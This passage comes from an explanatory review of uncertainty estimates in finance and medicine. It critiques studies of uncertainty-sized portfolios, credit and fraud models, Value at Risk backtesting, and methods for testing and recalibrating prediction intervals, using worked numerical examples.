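Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, argues that sizing positions by uncertainty can backfire when a model ranks stocks. The backtest covers about 100 US companies with links to AI, from February 2016 to February 2025. A model built from decision trees ranks them by expected return over the next 20 trading days, and the portfolio buys the top ten and shorts the bottom ten. The uncertainty measure, which is not Bayesian, comes from a separate model that learns from past errors to predict how far each stock's predicted rank will be from its actual rank. Sanderink then subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise.

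On a typical day, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.62 with forecast strength. The stocks the model ranked highest and lowest, which the portfolio trades, also had the most uncertain forecasts. Dividing each position by its uncertainty therefore takes money away from the trades with the strongest forecasts.

Much of this correlation follows from measuring errors in ranks. A forecast at the 50th percentile can be off by at most 50 percentile points, while one at the 95th can be off by 95. If the actual ranks were random, the average error would be 25 points for the first forecast and 45 for the second. The high uncertainty at the extremes is partly a product of the scale, and does not show that the model has less information about those stocks.

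Sanderink contrasts this with forecasts of returns, whose strength and uncertainty need not move together. They can move together, however, when each forecast is an estimated coefficient times a signal. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. A stock with a signal of 1 has a forecast of 0.5% and a standard error of 0.2 points, and a stock with a signal of 4 has a forecast of 2% and a standard error of 0.8 points. Dividing each forecast by its standard error gives 2.5 for both, so the investor would hold equal amounts of them even though the second has four times the expected return.

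*Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (Herculano, 2026) puts a prior on the coefficients that turn signals directly into portfolio weights, then chooses the weights while accounting for uncertainty about those coefficients. Ignoring this uncertainty makes a portfolio look better and safer than it is, and the problem grows with both the uncertainty and the size of the signals. When the uncertainty is included, a strong signal still leads to a larger position, but not as large as it would be if the coefficients were known.

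Instead of shrinking every uncertain position, Sanderink recommends a cap that reduces only the most uncertain 15%. The recommended strategy also has a "gate", which stops all trading when the model's recent record is poor. These are the annual Sharpe ratios, after a charge of 0.1% each time the portfolio changes:

| Strategy | Whole period | From 2024 (14 months) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal positions | 2.73 | 1.65 |
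| Gate, equal positions | 1.93 | −0.32 |
| Gate, sized by volatility | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| Gate, sized by volatility, with cap | 1.88 | 0.93 |
| Gate, sized by adjusted uncertainty | 1.99 | 0.95 |

The cap helped only in the last 14 months, which Sanderink had set aside as a final test. Over the whole period it made almost no difference. A Sharpe ratio from 14 monthly returns also has a standard error of about 0.9, so even 0.93 is not clearly different from zero. (The paper's introduction gives another set of ratios, in which the cap helps a little in both periods.)

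The version in the last row removes the part of the uncertainty that other variables explain, and it did slightly better than the cap. This result also conflicts with the paper's own account, in which sizing by uncertainty did worse than sizing by volatility. The correlation of 0.62 is good evidence that plain shrinking would reduce the strongest trades, but the table doesn't show that a cap is the best remedy. Sanderink also tried Liu and colleagues' sorting rule on these stocks. The best setting on data up to 2023 gave uncertainty a weight of only 0.05, which left the ranking almost unchanged.

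Allena's rule avoids part of this problem because it divides the forecast by its standard error, so a strong forecast can offset a large standard error. The rule also selected from thousands of stocks and could discard 90% of its candidates. A portfolio of 20 positions drawn from 100 stocks has few replacements for the stocks it drops.

### When the whole model stops working

In 2024, a rally in AI stocks made the model's rankings less accurate. The average correlation between its scores and the stocks' later returns fell from 0.072 to 0.010. Its average uncertainty was slightly lower during the failure (0.259) than at other times (0.271). Uncertainty averaged over all stocks was no better than guessing at predicting which days the model would perform poorly (AUROC about 0.50). The uncertainty for individual stocks still helped to identify which ones would have the largest ranking errors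 on a given day.

Allena's standard errors rose during market crises, averaging 2.31 points in crisis months compared with 1.06 points over the whole test period, because inputs such as volatility were far from their usual values. But the link between inputs and returns can change while the inputs look normal, and a score that depends only on the inputs cannot detect this. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) examines the same problem for models that rank stocks.

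Sanderink's gate instead relies mainly on how well the model's recent rankings matched the returns that followed. It predicted whether the model would work with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for a gate based on an index of expected market volatility. At the chosen setting, the model's rankings were useful on 80% of the days when the gate allowed trading, but the gate kept the investor out of the market 47% of the time.

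The gate greatly reduced profit. Without it, the strategy had a much higher Sharpe ratio in both periods, including the months when the model was expected to fail. A gate can correctly identify days when a model is less reliable and still reduce profit, if the model would have made money on many of the days the gate skips. The Sharpe ratio doesn't capture everything an investor might care about when comparing a portfolio that trades continuously with one that often holds nothing. But the worst loss in the crisis periods was 7.4% without the gate and 6.7% with the gate and the cap, which is a small improvement for so much lost profit.

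### Hindsight in the backtests

Even after counting trading costs, a backtest may overstate what an investor could have earned in live trading. *Real Time ML* (2024) argues that the gains reported in earlier machine-learning studies may be too high because researchers chose inputs that only later studies found to predict returns, and an investor at the time could not have known about them. To reduce this advantage of hindsight, it builds more than 18,000 signals mechanically from companies' financial statements instead of starting with published signals.

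The concern applies to Allena's test, which assumes an investor in 1987 had company features that researchers assembled decades later. The investor would not have had Monte Carlo dropout either. This hindsight raises the returns of the conventional, matched and confident portfolios alike, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the returns. It could still distort the differences if the network is most confident about stocks for which the published signals worked unusually well.

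Profits can also fade as other investors find the same patterns. Spears tested another Bayesian strategy, based on unusual price moves reversing, on 29 years of US stock data. It remained profitable after transaction costs, but its performance weakened over time, especially in the most recent years. Those years are a better guide than the 29-year average for a fund that starts using such a strategy today.

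## Loans, fraud alerts and bank loss forecasts

A lender can compare the interval around an applicant's default risk with the break-even risk, above which the loan loses money on average. The lender approves the loan if the whole interval is below the break-even risk and declines it if the whole interval is above. If the interval includes the break-even risk, a loan officer can look for more information, such as pay slips or a record of rent payments.

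### One loan application

Suppose Maya asks to borrow $10,000. The lender gains G = $800 if she repays and loses L = $7,200 if she defaults. With a default risk of p, the expected profit is (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is zero at

break-even risk = G / (G + L) = 800 / 8,000 = 10%

The lender estimates Maya's risk from similar borrowers, using the same kind of Beta distribution as the clinic. Her posterior is Beta(4, 46), roughly equivalent to data on 50 past borrowers, four of whom defaulted. Her average risk is 8%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 17%, so the lender refers her application to a loan officer. Another applicant, Noah, resembles a much larger group of past borrowers, and his posterior is Beta(80, 920). His average risk is also 8%, but his interval runs from 6.4% to 9.8%, so the lender approves him automatically.

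A lender that had to decide immediately should approve both loans, because each has an expected profit of $160. There is a 26% chance that the default rate among borrowers like Maya is above 10%, and learning that rate before deciding would be worth $64 on average. A $100 review is therefore not worthwhile if it only narrows the interval. It could still be worthwhile if the officer learns something that sets Maya apart from similar borrowers, for example that she is about to lose her job.

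The break-even risk differs between customers. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculates it separately for each one in two credit datasets, where the costs of mistakes vary widely. The break-even risk also depends on how else the lender could use the money. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes a lender who refuses one customer lends to an average customer instead. If an average customer has a 5% risk and the same terms as Maya, that loan has an expected profit of $400. Turning Maya away when she would have repaid then costs only $400, and the break-even risk falls to about 5%. A lender with limited funds should therefore decline both Maya and Noah.

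### Credit models tested on predictions

Mbuvha and colleagues applied Bayesian neural networks to Taiwanese credit card data and argued that lenders need to know how uncertain a default probability is. But they tested only how well the networks ranked and classified cardholders, not whether predictions with wide uncertainty ranges were wrong more often or whether a lender would have made more money by using those ranges.

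Their results also show why a good ranking is not enough. Two column headings in the paper's table of errors appear to be switched. *Credit scoring using neural networks and SURE posterior probability calibration* (Garcin and Stéphan, 2021) gives a default rate of 22% for the same data, and the table matches that rate only if the headings are swapped. With the headings swapped, the network with the standard prior caught 934 of the 1,979 defaulters in the test data and wrongly marked 614 reliable customers as defaulters. The network with a separate prior for each input had the higher AUROC but caught only 754 defaulters, and it wrongly marked 331 reliable customers.

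With Maya's costs, those mistakes would total $8.0 million for the first network and $9.1 million for the second. The totals are probably this high because both networks used a cutoff far above the break-even risk of 10%. Garcin and Stéphan warn that most software uses a cutoff of 50%, which works poorly for data with few defaulters.

In *Propensity-to-Pay* (2020), Bashar, Astin-Walmsley and colleagues predicted whether households in Queensland, Australia, would pay their energy bills on time. They used 5.05 million bills and 34 inputs, such as the customer's age, the length of the billing period and the typical income in the area, and tested their models on the most recent fifth of the bills. A Bayesian neural network trained with Bayes by Backprop was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. Always predicting on-time payment would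 have been right 58.5% of the time. The Bayesian network identified 47% of the late payers, compared with 58% for XGBoost and 74% for an ordinary neural network.

Bashar and colleagues suggest sorting customers into those predicted to pay, those predicted not to pay, and those for whom the network's prediction is uncertain. The company could then weigh the costs before offering help to the uncertain group. They did not test this plan, and they illustrate the network's uncertainty with only four customers. They call the prediction for one of these customers more certain than for another because the logarithms of the sampled probabilities ran from −50 to 0 instead of −160 to 0. But a logarithm of −50 means a probability of about 2 in 10 billion trillion, so both ranges run from almost 0% to 100%. A company should measure the spread on the probability scale before using it to sort customers.

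*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* comes closer to measuring financial outcomes by testing which measures of a model's uncertainty are associated with lower costs in credit approval. A measure designed for yes-or-no decisions matched those costs best, even though the distribution of costs it assumes was wrong for one of the two datasets. This helps a lender choose between models, but it does not show that sending uncertain applicants to a loan officer would raise profits.

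How loan officers respond to a model's prediction also matters. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw a model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could then change their rating. Each prediction was a single probability, so the experiment cannot show how loan officers would respond to an interval.

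### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used data from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. The company had accepted 53,698 applications and rejected 536,459. About 12% of the accepted borrowers defaulted, but nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

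This makes an interval for a declined applicant very hard to check. Suppose loan officers turn down some applicants because of worrying signs that never enter the database. Among applicants with the same recorded details, 6% of those who got a loan defaulted, but 15% of those who were turned down would have. A model trained on the approved loans could give all these applicants a default risk interval of 5% to 7%. Its coverage would look excellent on loans with known outcomes, and more data of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting it for declined applicants.

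A common correction, called augmentation, gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected ones. If similar applications have an 80% chance of rejection, each approved one counts 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times. This assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to default, which is false in the example above. Mancisidor and colleagues found no study in which augmentation significantly improved a model or corrected the bias. Another popular method models approval and default together. Its results are mixed, and critics say it fails when the bias is strong.

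Mancisidor and colleagues instead built Bayesian models that consider both possible outcomes for each rejected application, weighted by their estimated probabilities. They report that these models predict better than earlier corrections. But Lending Club has no recorded outcomes for rejected applicants, so testing on its data can't show whether the estimated probabilities for them were right.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants from those the lender would normally decline. Suppose their true default risk is 20%. On Maya's terms, each loan would lose $800 on average, so 100 loans would cost about $80,000. If 20 of the 100 defaulted, the 95% interval for the group's risk would still run from about 13% to 29%. Smaller loans would make the experiment cheaper, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. The lender would also have to wait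 up to three years for results on 36-month loans like those in the Lending Club data.

Selective labels can also keep some groups from getting credit. Maya and Noah have the same average risk, but only Maya gets a flag, because the lender has seen few borrowers like her. Young people and recent immigrants often have short or incomplete borrowing records, and *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) notes that US credit scores are missing more often for minority applicants. The paper models a bank that maximises expected profit while limiting the chance that profit will fall below a chosen floor. If such a bank allowed only a 5% chance of losing money on a group, it would lend to people like Noah, whose group has about a 1% chance of being unprofitable, and refuse people like Maya. It would then never collect the repayment records that could narrow Maya's interval.

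An uncertainty flag can help applicants with little credit history if it leads loan officers to check rent payments and approve more of these applicants, but it could harm them if the review takes weeks or officers treat the flag as a bad sign. A lender should therefore compare approval rates and waiting times for flagged and unflagged applicants with the same average predicted risk.

### Fraud alerts

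Fraud teams face a tighter limit on reviews because a bank handles far more card payments than its staff can check. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model raises alerts on a small share of cases and human reviewers see only those, so they never see a fraud that raises no alert.

*Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning* (2021) tested flags for uncertain predictions on 12,398 online payments, about half of them fraudulent. An ensemble of 30 networks flagged payments whose predictions had high entropy. The flags caught 67% of the prediction errors, but only 32% of the flagged predictions were wrong, so reviewers would check about three payments for every error they found. These figures imply that the ensemble flagged about 19% of all payments. Monte Carlo dropout gave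 similar results.

As with the eye scans, an ordinary network's probability could produce the same kind of flag. If the study measured entropy in bits, its cutoff of 0.4 flags every payment with an average fraud probability between 8% and 92%. In practice, nearly all payments are genuine, so the flagged share would be different.

Hirnschall (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used interval widths and also measured costs. The data were 594,643 simulated payments modelled on those of a Spanish bank, 7,200 of them fraudulent. The model learned from a small set of payments labelled as genuine or fraudulent, many unlabelled ones, and artificial payment histories that a second network generated. Hirnschall drew the posterior samples using a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works on small batches of data.

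Wrong predictions usually had wider 90% intervals than correct ones. The AUROC for detecting errors by interval width rose from 0.87 with 2,595 labelled payments to 0.93 with 25,946. Hirnschall did not compare interval width with the predicted probability alone, which may have detected errors as well.

For the cost test, a missed fraud cost the full amount of the payment and a false alarm cost 2% of it. The bank could investigate or block only 0.5% of payments, or about 290 of the 58,000 in the test data. The average costs were:

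| Labelled payments | Bayesian model | Ordinary neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,595 | €79,800 | €96,000 | €146,600 |
| 5,190 | €73,600 | €78,500 | €127,200 |
| 25,946 | €66,500 | €68,000 | €103,500 |

The Bayesian model cost much less than the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), but almost as much as the ordinary network when labels were plentiful. With the fewest labels, it cost €16,200 less than the ordinary network, but this difference was smaller than the ordinary network's standard deviation of €24,500 across five repeats. Unlike the Bayesian model, the ordinary network did not learn from the unlabelled payments, so the difference may not be due to the Bayesian part.

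More importantly, Hirnschall chose the payments to review by their average fraud probability, not by the width of their intervals. The test therefore supports the model's ranking of payments but doesn't show whether flagging uncertain ones would help. A bank could test this by reserving some of its fixed number of reviews for payments with wide intervals and checking whether total losses fall. Hirnschall also warns that repeated fraud can come to resemble a customer's normal spending. In that case the model might give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty.

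Fraud teams also work with selective and late labels. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine, and a cardholder may take weeks to report a fraud. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a bank automate decisions in a range of scores only if randomised audits with known outcomes already support doing so, and that analysts handle the other cases. This is slower than relying on a model's interval, but it gives the bank direct evidence about the cases it wants to automate.

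### Value at Risk

Banks also forecast losses on everything they hold for trading. A 99% one-day Value at Risk (VaR) of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. VaR is a one-sided prediction interval, because the bank needs a limit only on its losses.

Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a bank that uses its own model must compare its VaR with its actual results over about 250 trading days. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR counts as an exception. A correct model should produce 250 × 1% = 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. A bank with more exceptions must hold more capital. In the current Basel standard, the multiplier on the model's risk estimate rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the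 red zone.

If exceptions occur independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

| True chance of an exception each day | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A red result is strong evidence that a model is bad. A green result is only weak evidence that it is good, because a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of a green result. The count also ignores the size and timing of the losses, so a model with four exceptions in one week, each a loss of ten times the VaR, can still be in the green zone.

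A Bayesian VaR takes the 99% limit from the predictive distribution, so it includes uncertainty about the model's own parameters. Suppose daily results follow a normal distribution with mean zero and constant volatility, which the bank estimates from the last 20 days. The usual method sets the VaR at 2.33 times the estimated volatility. This leaves out the error in that estimate, and losses exceed the VaR on about 1.5% of days, or 3.8 times a year. With a standard flat prior, the Bayesian VaR is 2.53 times the estimated volatility, and losses exceed it on average 2.5 times a year, which matches the intended 1% of days. With 250 days of data, the Bayesian multiple is 2.34, almost the same as the usual 2.33.

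In *Financial Time Series Uncertainty*, a review of probabilistic AI methods, Eggen, Espe and colleagues (2026) see the methods' main advantage as measuring both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and forecasting the whole distribution. The full distribution is useful because VaR gives only the point where the worst 1% of losses begin, not how large those losses could be. But if markets have far more extreme days than a bell curve allows, averaging over the curve's parameters does little to correct the model.

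A Bayesian network can also make VaR more forward-looking. It is a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities, not a Bayesian neural network. A bank could use it to link interest rates and other conditions to a trading desk's returns, instead of assuming that the next few months will resemble the last few.

VaR also applies to loans. *Minimizing the Value-at-Risk of Loan Portfolio via Deep Neural Networks* (2025) predicts a range of returns for each peer-to-peer loan, then simulates the whole portfolio as if the loans' returns were independent. That assumption can badly understate the risk. If 1,000 loans each have an independent 5% risk of default, there is only about a 1% chance of more than 67 defaults. Now suppose the risk is 4% in normal years and 9% in recessions, which occur one year in five. The average risk is still 5%, but there is now about a 1% chance of more than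 105 defaults. Even precise intervals for individual loans would not show this extra risk, because it comes from borrowers defaulting together.

### What US bank supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies on April 17, 2026, asks banks to understand their models' limits and compare predictions with real outcomes. If a bank has to use a model before fully checking it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends that independent experts challenge each important model. But it does not ask for an interval around each prediction, and it mentions uncertainty only once, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose. The 2011 guidance it replaced suggested reporting a range of outputs to show uncertainty.

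The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers ordinary statistical and machine-learning models, including Bayesian ones, but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, a US bank that wants to flag uncertain loan applications has to set its own standard for how accurate the intervals must be.

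## How to test and repair the intervals

To test its prediction intervals, a hospital or a fund can count how many recorded outcomes fell inside them, using cases that the model did not learn from. (The Value at Risk backtests that banks run are a one-sided version of this.)

Suppose a model's 95% intervals contained 920 of 1,000 new outcomes. Correct intervals would contain 950 on average, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9. The count is more than four standard errors too low, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In a subgroup of 50 cases, however, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If the intervals contained 46 of those 50 outcomes, coverage would again be 92%, but correct intervals would contain 46 or fewer about 24% of the time.

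These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 outcomes are the returns of 50 stocks in each of 20 months, and that misses in the same month have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error is then 2.4 times as large, so 920 is less than two standard errors below 950.

Anyone who runs many tests should also expect some failures by chance. *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021) tests 48 credible intervals from a medical screening model, each on 500 simulated datasets. It adjusts the pass mark for the number of tests, so observed coverage of about 91% passes, whereas a single test would require about 93%.

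### Reliability curves, ranks and widths

A model's intervals can have the right coverage at 95% and the wrong coverage at 50%. A reliability curve shows this by plotting observed coverage against every stated level. The curve follows the diagonal when coverage is correct and falls below it when the intervals contain too few outcomes.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst groups patients by predicted risk and plots the share of each group that had the event. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between predicted and observed risk. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, warns that this measure is biased in finite samples. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk close to 20% and each group has 50 patients, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4.5 percentage points.

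The probability integral transform tests the whole predictive distribution at once. For each case, the analyst computes

u = F(y)

where y is the outcome and F(y) is the probability that the model gave to a value of y or lower. If a stock has a forecast of 1% with a standard deviation of 10 points and then returns −9%, u is 0.16. When the predictive distributions are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many such values is flat. A pile-up at both ends means that the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If the true standard deviation were 15 points instead of 10, the lowest and highest tenths of the histogram would hold 39% of the outcomes instead of 20%, and the 95% intervals would contain only 81%.

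Coverage says little without the width, because anyone can reach 95% with wide enough intervals. Suppose half of a fund's stocks have a monthly volatility of 5 points and half have 15. The fund can give every stock the same interval or fit the interval to the stock's volatility:

| Method | Average width | Coverage, calm stocks | Coverage, volatile stocks | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
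| Same interval for every stock | 49 points | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Interval fitted to volatility | 39 points | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both methods pass the overall coverage test, but the first has wider intervals on average and can't be used to warn about a particular stock. A single score can combine width and coverage. For a 95% interval, the usual score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. A lower average is better.

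### Why nobody can check one patient's risk

Counting how often outcomes fall inside the interval does not work for an interval around a patient's risk. Sam's interval for the risk of death within 30 days ran from 1.1% to 8.5%, but Sam will either die or survive, and neither outcome is a number inside that interval. Survival would also be unsurprising whether the true risk was 1% or 20%.

A patient may not have one true risk to compare the interval with. Barreñada and colleagues point out that a patient belongs to many groups at once, such as people of the same age or with the same blood pressure, and each group has its own rate of death. Models that predict well across a population can also still disagree about individual patients. Their ovarian cancer models had an average AUROC of at least 0.92, but even with 10,000 training patients, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the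 majority about whether a given patient's risk was above the 10% threshold for surgery.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a related limit. Suppose no two patients have exactly the same features, and a method's intervals are guaranteed to contain patients' true risks 95% of the time, whatever the link between features and risk. The intervals must then also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If everyone's true risk were 20%, the intervals would have to be at least 87.5 percentage points wide on average, even with unlimited data.

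This is because the data would look the same whether every patient had a 20% risk or one patient in five was certain to die and the rest were certain to live. An interval that is safe in both cases has to reach 0% or 100%. Sam's interval can be narrow only because the model assumes that patients with similar features have similar risks.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that assumption-free intervals can shrink if the number of distinct kinds of patient is much smaller than the square of the sample size, because some kinds then appear more than once. For example, 1,000 patients drawn from 10,000 equally common kinds would include about 50 pairs of the same kind, and comparing outcomes within these pairs gives some information about how much the risk varies within a kind.

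In a simulation, researchers choose the true risks themselves, so they can check the intervals directly, as Sadatsafavi and Riley did for intervals like Sam's. Ebrahim used simulations to test predicted risks from logistic regression and from three tabular foundation models, which are large networks that learn from simulated tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. Each model had up to 3,000 training patients. Ebrahim counted a model as calibrated if its average risk was right and its risks were neither too extreme nor too moderate. With 3,000 patients and an event that affected 10% or 30% of them, only 63% to 83% of training samples produced a calibrated model. For an event that affected 3%, the figure was 35% to 50%. (These ranges cover the main regression method and two of the networks. The third network did worse.)

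Simulations can also test whether an approximation such as variational inference has distorted the intervals. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) describes a method with four steps:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior and simulate a dataset from them.
2. Compute the approximate credible set for that dataset and record whether it contains the true values.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a regression that predicts a hit from summaries of the dataset.
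4. Put the summaries of the real dataset into the regression to estimate the coverage of its credible set.

This checks the approximation but not the model, because the simulated data come from the same model. The regression also failed to give sensible estimates on a large problem.

Real records can show whether predicted risks are right on average within a group. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 3.6%, about 36 should die, and 60 deaths would be strong evidence that the predictions are too low. But 36 deaths would not show that each patient's predicted risk was right, because about 36 would also be expected to die if half of the patients had a true risk of 1.2% and the other half 6%.

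*Effective sample size* (2023) suggests expressing the uncertainty in a patient's predicted risk as the number of similar patients whose average outcome would give an equally precise estimate. This number is p × (1−p) divided by the epistemic variance. It is about 16 for Anna and about 940 for Ben, although both have a risk of 25%. A doctor may find these numbers easier to grasp than a variance, but they are correct only if the model is. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a possible starting point, withholding predictions that rest on fewer than 10 effective patients.

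### Coverage within groups

Intervals can have roughly the right coverage on average but be too narrow for some groups and too wide for others. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, Fong and Holmes (2021) simulated five groups whose outcomes had different amounts of noise, then fitted a Bayesian model that assumed the same noise in every group. The model's 80% intervals contained 83% of outcomes overall, but 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the least noisy.

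A hospital should therefore check coverage separately for the groups that matter to its decisions, such as older patients or those from a particular clinic. It can't check every combination of features, because the groups soon become too small to test. Barber cites proofs that, without assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every exact set of features and still give intervals of finite length.

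Hospitals are natural groups for checking calibration. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) compares ways to draw a reliability curve for each hospital or other cluster, with a 95% prediction interval around it. In simulations, the intervals' average coverage was 94% or 95% for three versions and 83% for a fourth, and no method was right in every scenario.

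### Testing a Bayesian network region by region

Groups such as hospitals are easy to define in advance, but a network may be wrong in a region of its inputs that nobody thought to examine. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose a way to find such regions. The method, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with an engineering company, has four steps:

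1. Train two Bayesian networks on the same data, one with an accurate but slow method (Markov chain Monte Carlo) and one with a faster approximation.
2. For each test input, measure how far apart the two predictive distributions are. They tend to differ most where there were no training data.
3. Split the inputs into regions where the distance is similar, with enough test cases in each.
4. Test the calibration of the predictions in each region.

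The last step uses one of two tests. The first averages the squared errors after dividing each by its predicted variance:

T = (1/S) × Σ (y − μ)² / σ²

Here S is the number of test cases in the region, and μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance. T should be close to 1. With 200 cases and a 1% significance level, a value above 1.28 means the network is overconfident or biased, and a value below 0.76 means its intervals are too wide. This test assumes normally distributed errors. The second test, which doesn't, counts how many outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals.

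Walker and colleagues tried the method on two invented curves. For the first, the training inputs ran from −5 to 5 with a gap in the middle, and the test inputs ran from −6 to 6. Both tests rejected the predictions beyond −5 and 5, where there were no training data. But in the central gap, two of the four approximate networks were well calibrated, while the other two were overconfident or biased in places. A simple rule that accepts predictions only near training data would have rejected the good predictions in the gap along with the bad ones.

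The method is far from ready for use in a hospital. Both curves had a single input, and the search for regions has not yet been extended to many inputs. The method also needs test outcomes in every region, and a hospital has none for kinds of patients it has never treated. Even a region that passes may not be safe, because with 200 test cases, a region with a true coverage of 90% would pass the counting test about half the time.

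### Recalibration on held-out data

If the intervals are too narrow everywhere, the simplest repair is to widen them all by the same factor. The analyst sets aside some cases, divides the size of each error by its predicted standard deviation, and finds the value that 95% of the ratios fall at or below. This value replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. In the example with 920 hits, it would be about 2.19 if the errors are bell-shaped, which makes every interval 12% wider. This corrects the average coverage but leaves the order of the widths unchanged, so it can't fix a flag that marks the wrong cases.

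For predicted risks, the usual repair is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The analyst estimates a and b from local patients. Changing a raises or lowers all the risks, and a value of b below 1 makes them less extreme. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never decreases.

Ebrahim tested these repairs on real data and in simulations. In one set of stroke patients, 80% of the training population died or became dependent, compared with 55% of the new population, so every model predicted risks that were far too high. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 20–22 percentage points to 1.4–2.3. In a sepsis dataset, where the outcome rate rose from 4.9% in the training population to 19% in the new one, recalibration cut the gap from 12–14 points to about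 3.

Recalibrating on too few patients can increase a model's error. In one simulated scenario, recalibration on 100 patients raised a network's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. Isotonic regression was the worst option with either 100 or 500 patients. Recalibrating on 500 patients did not improve most models already trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, and it raised error by as much as 1.1 points. A hospital should recalibrate if its patients differ from the training population or the training sample was small, and otherwise leave the model unchanged.

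Ebrahim also tried a rule that recalibrates a model when a statistical test finds a problem, then flags the model if a second test still finds one. About 87% of the flags were right. But only about half of the models that were recalibrated and not flagged were adequately calibrated.

A hospital can apply the same correction to both ends of a credible interval. If local death rates call for adding 0.5 to the log-odds, Sam's interval moves from 1.1%–8.5% to 1.9%–13.2%. This calculation treats the correction as exact, but the correction is an estimate. If 5% of local patients die, its standard error is about 0.2 with 500 patients, and including that error would make Sam's interval about 7% wider on the log-odds scale. With 100 patients, the standard error is about 0.46 and the interval would be about 32% wider.

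### Bayesian networks compared with recalibrated ones

A Bayesian network averages over many plausible settings, which might make recalibration unnecessary. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, compared the two approaches on 20 public datasets and one simulated one. They trained a small Bayesian network by variational inference and an ordinary network of the same size, then recalibrated the ordinary one in three ways. These are the logarithmic losses on four of the datasets, where lower is better, and the average rank on all of them:

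| Method | Breast cancer, diagnosis | Breast cancer, prognosis | Credit approval | German credit | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.071 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.566 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.080 | 0.585 | 0.491 | 0.525 | 2.8 |
| With beta calibration | 0.165 | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.517 | 2.7 |
| With logistic calibration | 0.176 | 0.595 | 0.438 | 0.517 | 3.2 |
| With isotonic calibration | 0.156 | 1.778 | 0.898 | 0.533 | 4.3 |

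(Beta calibration is a variant of logistic calibration for scores between 0 and 1.)

The Bayesian network had the best average rank, but it clearly outperformed only isotonic calibration. It was the best method on both cancer datasets and the worst on German credit. Recalibration often made the ordinary network worse, probably because the datasets were small. The prognosis data had only 194 patients, and isotonic calibration needs many cases in each range of scores.

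Some of the Bayesian network's largest gains also had little to do with calibration. On three datasets, the ordinary network's loss matched that of a model that gives every case the same probability, so it had apparently learned nothing, and recalibration cannot fix that. The logarithmic loss depends on both calibration and how well a model tells cases apart, so it is hard to separate the two. The results support trying a Bayesian network on a small table of data, but they do not justify assuming that its probabilities are right.

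### Conformal prediction around a Bayesian model

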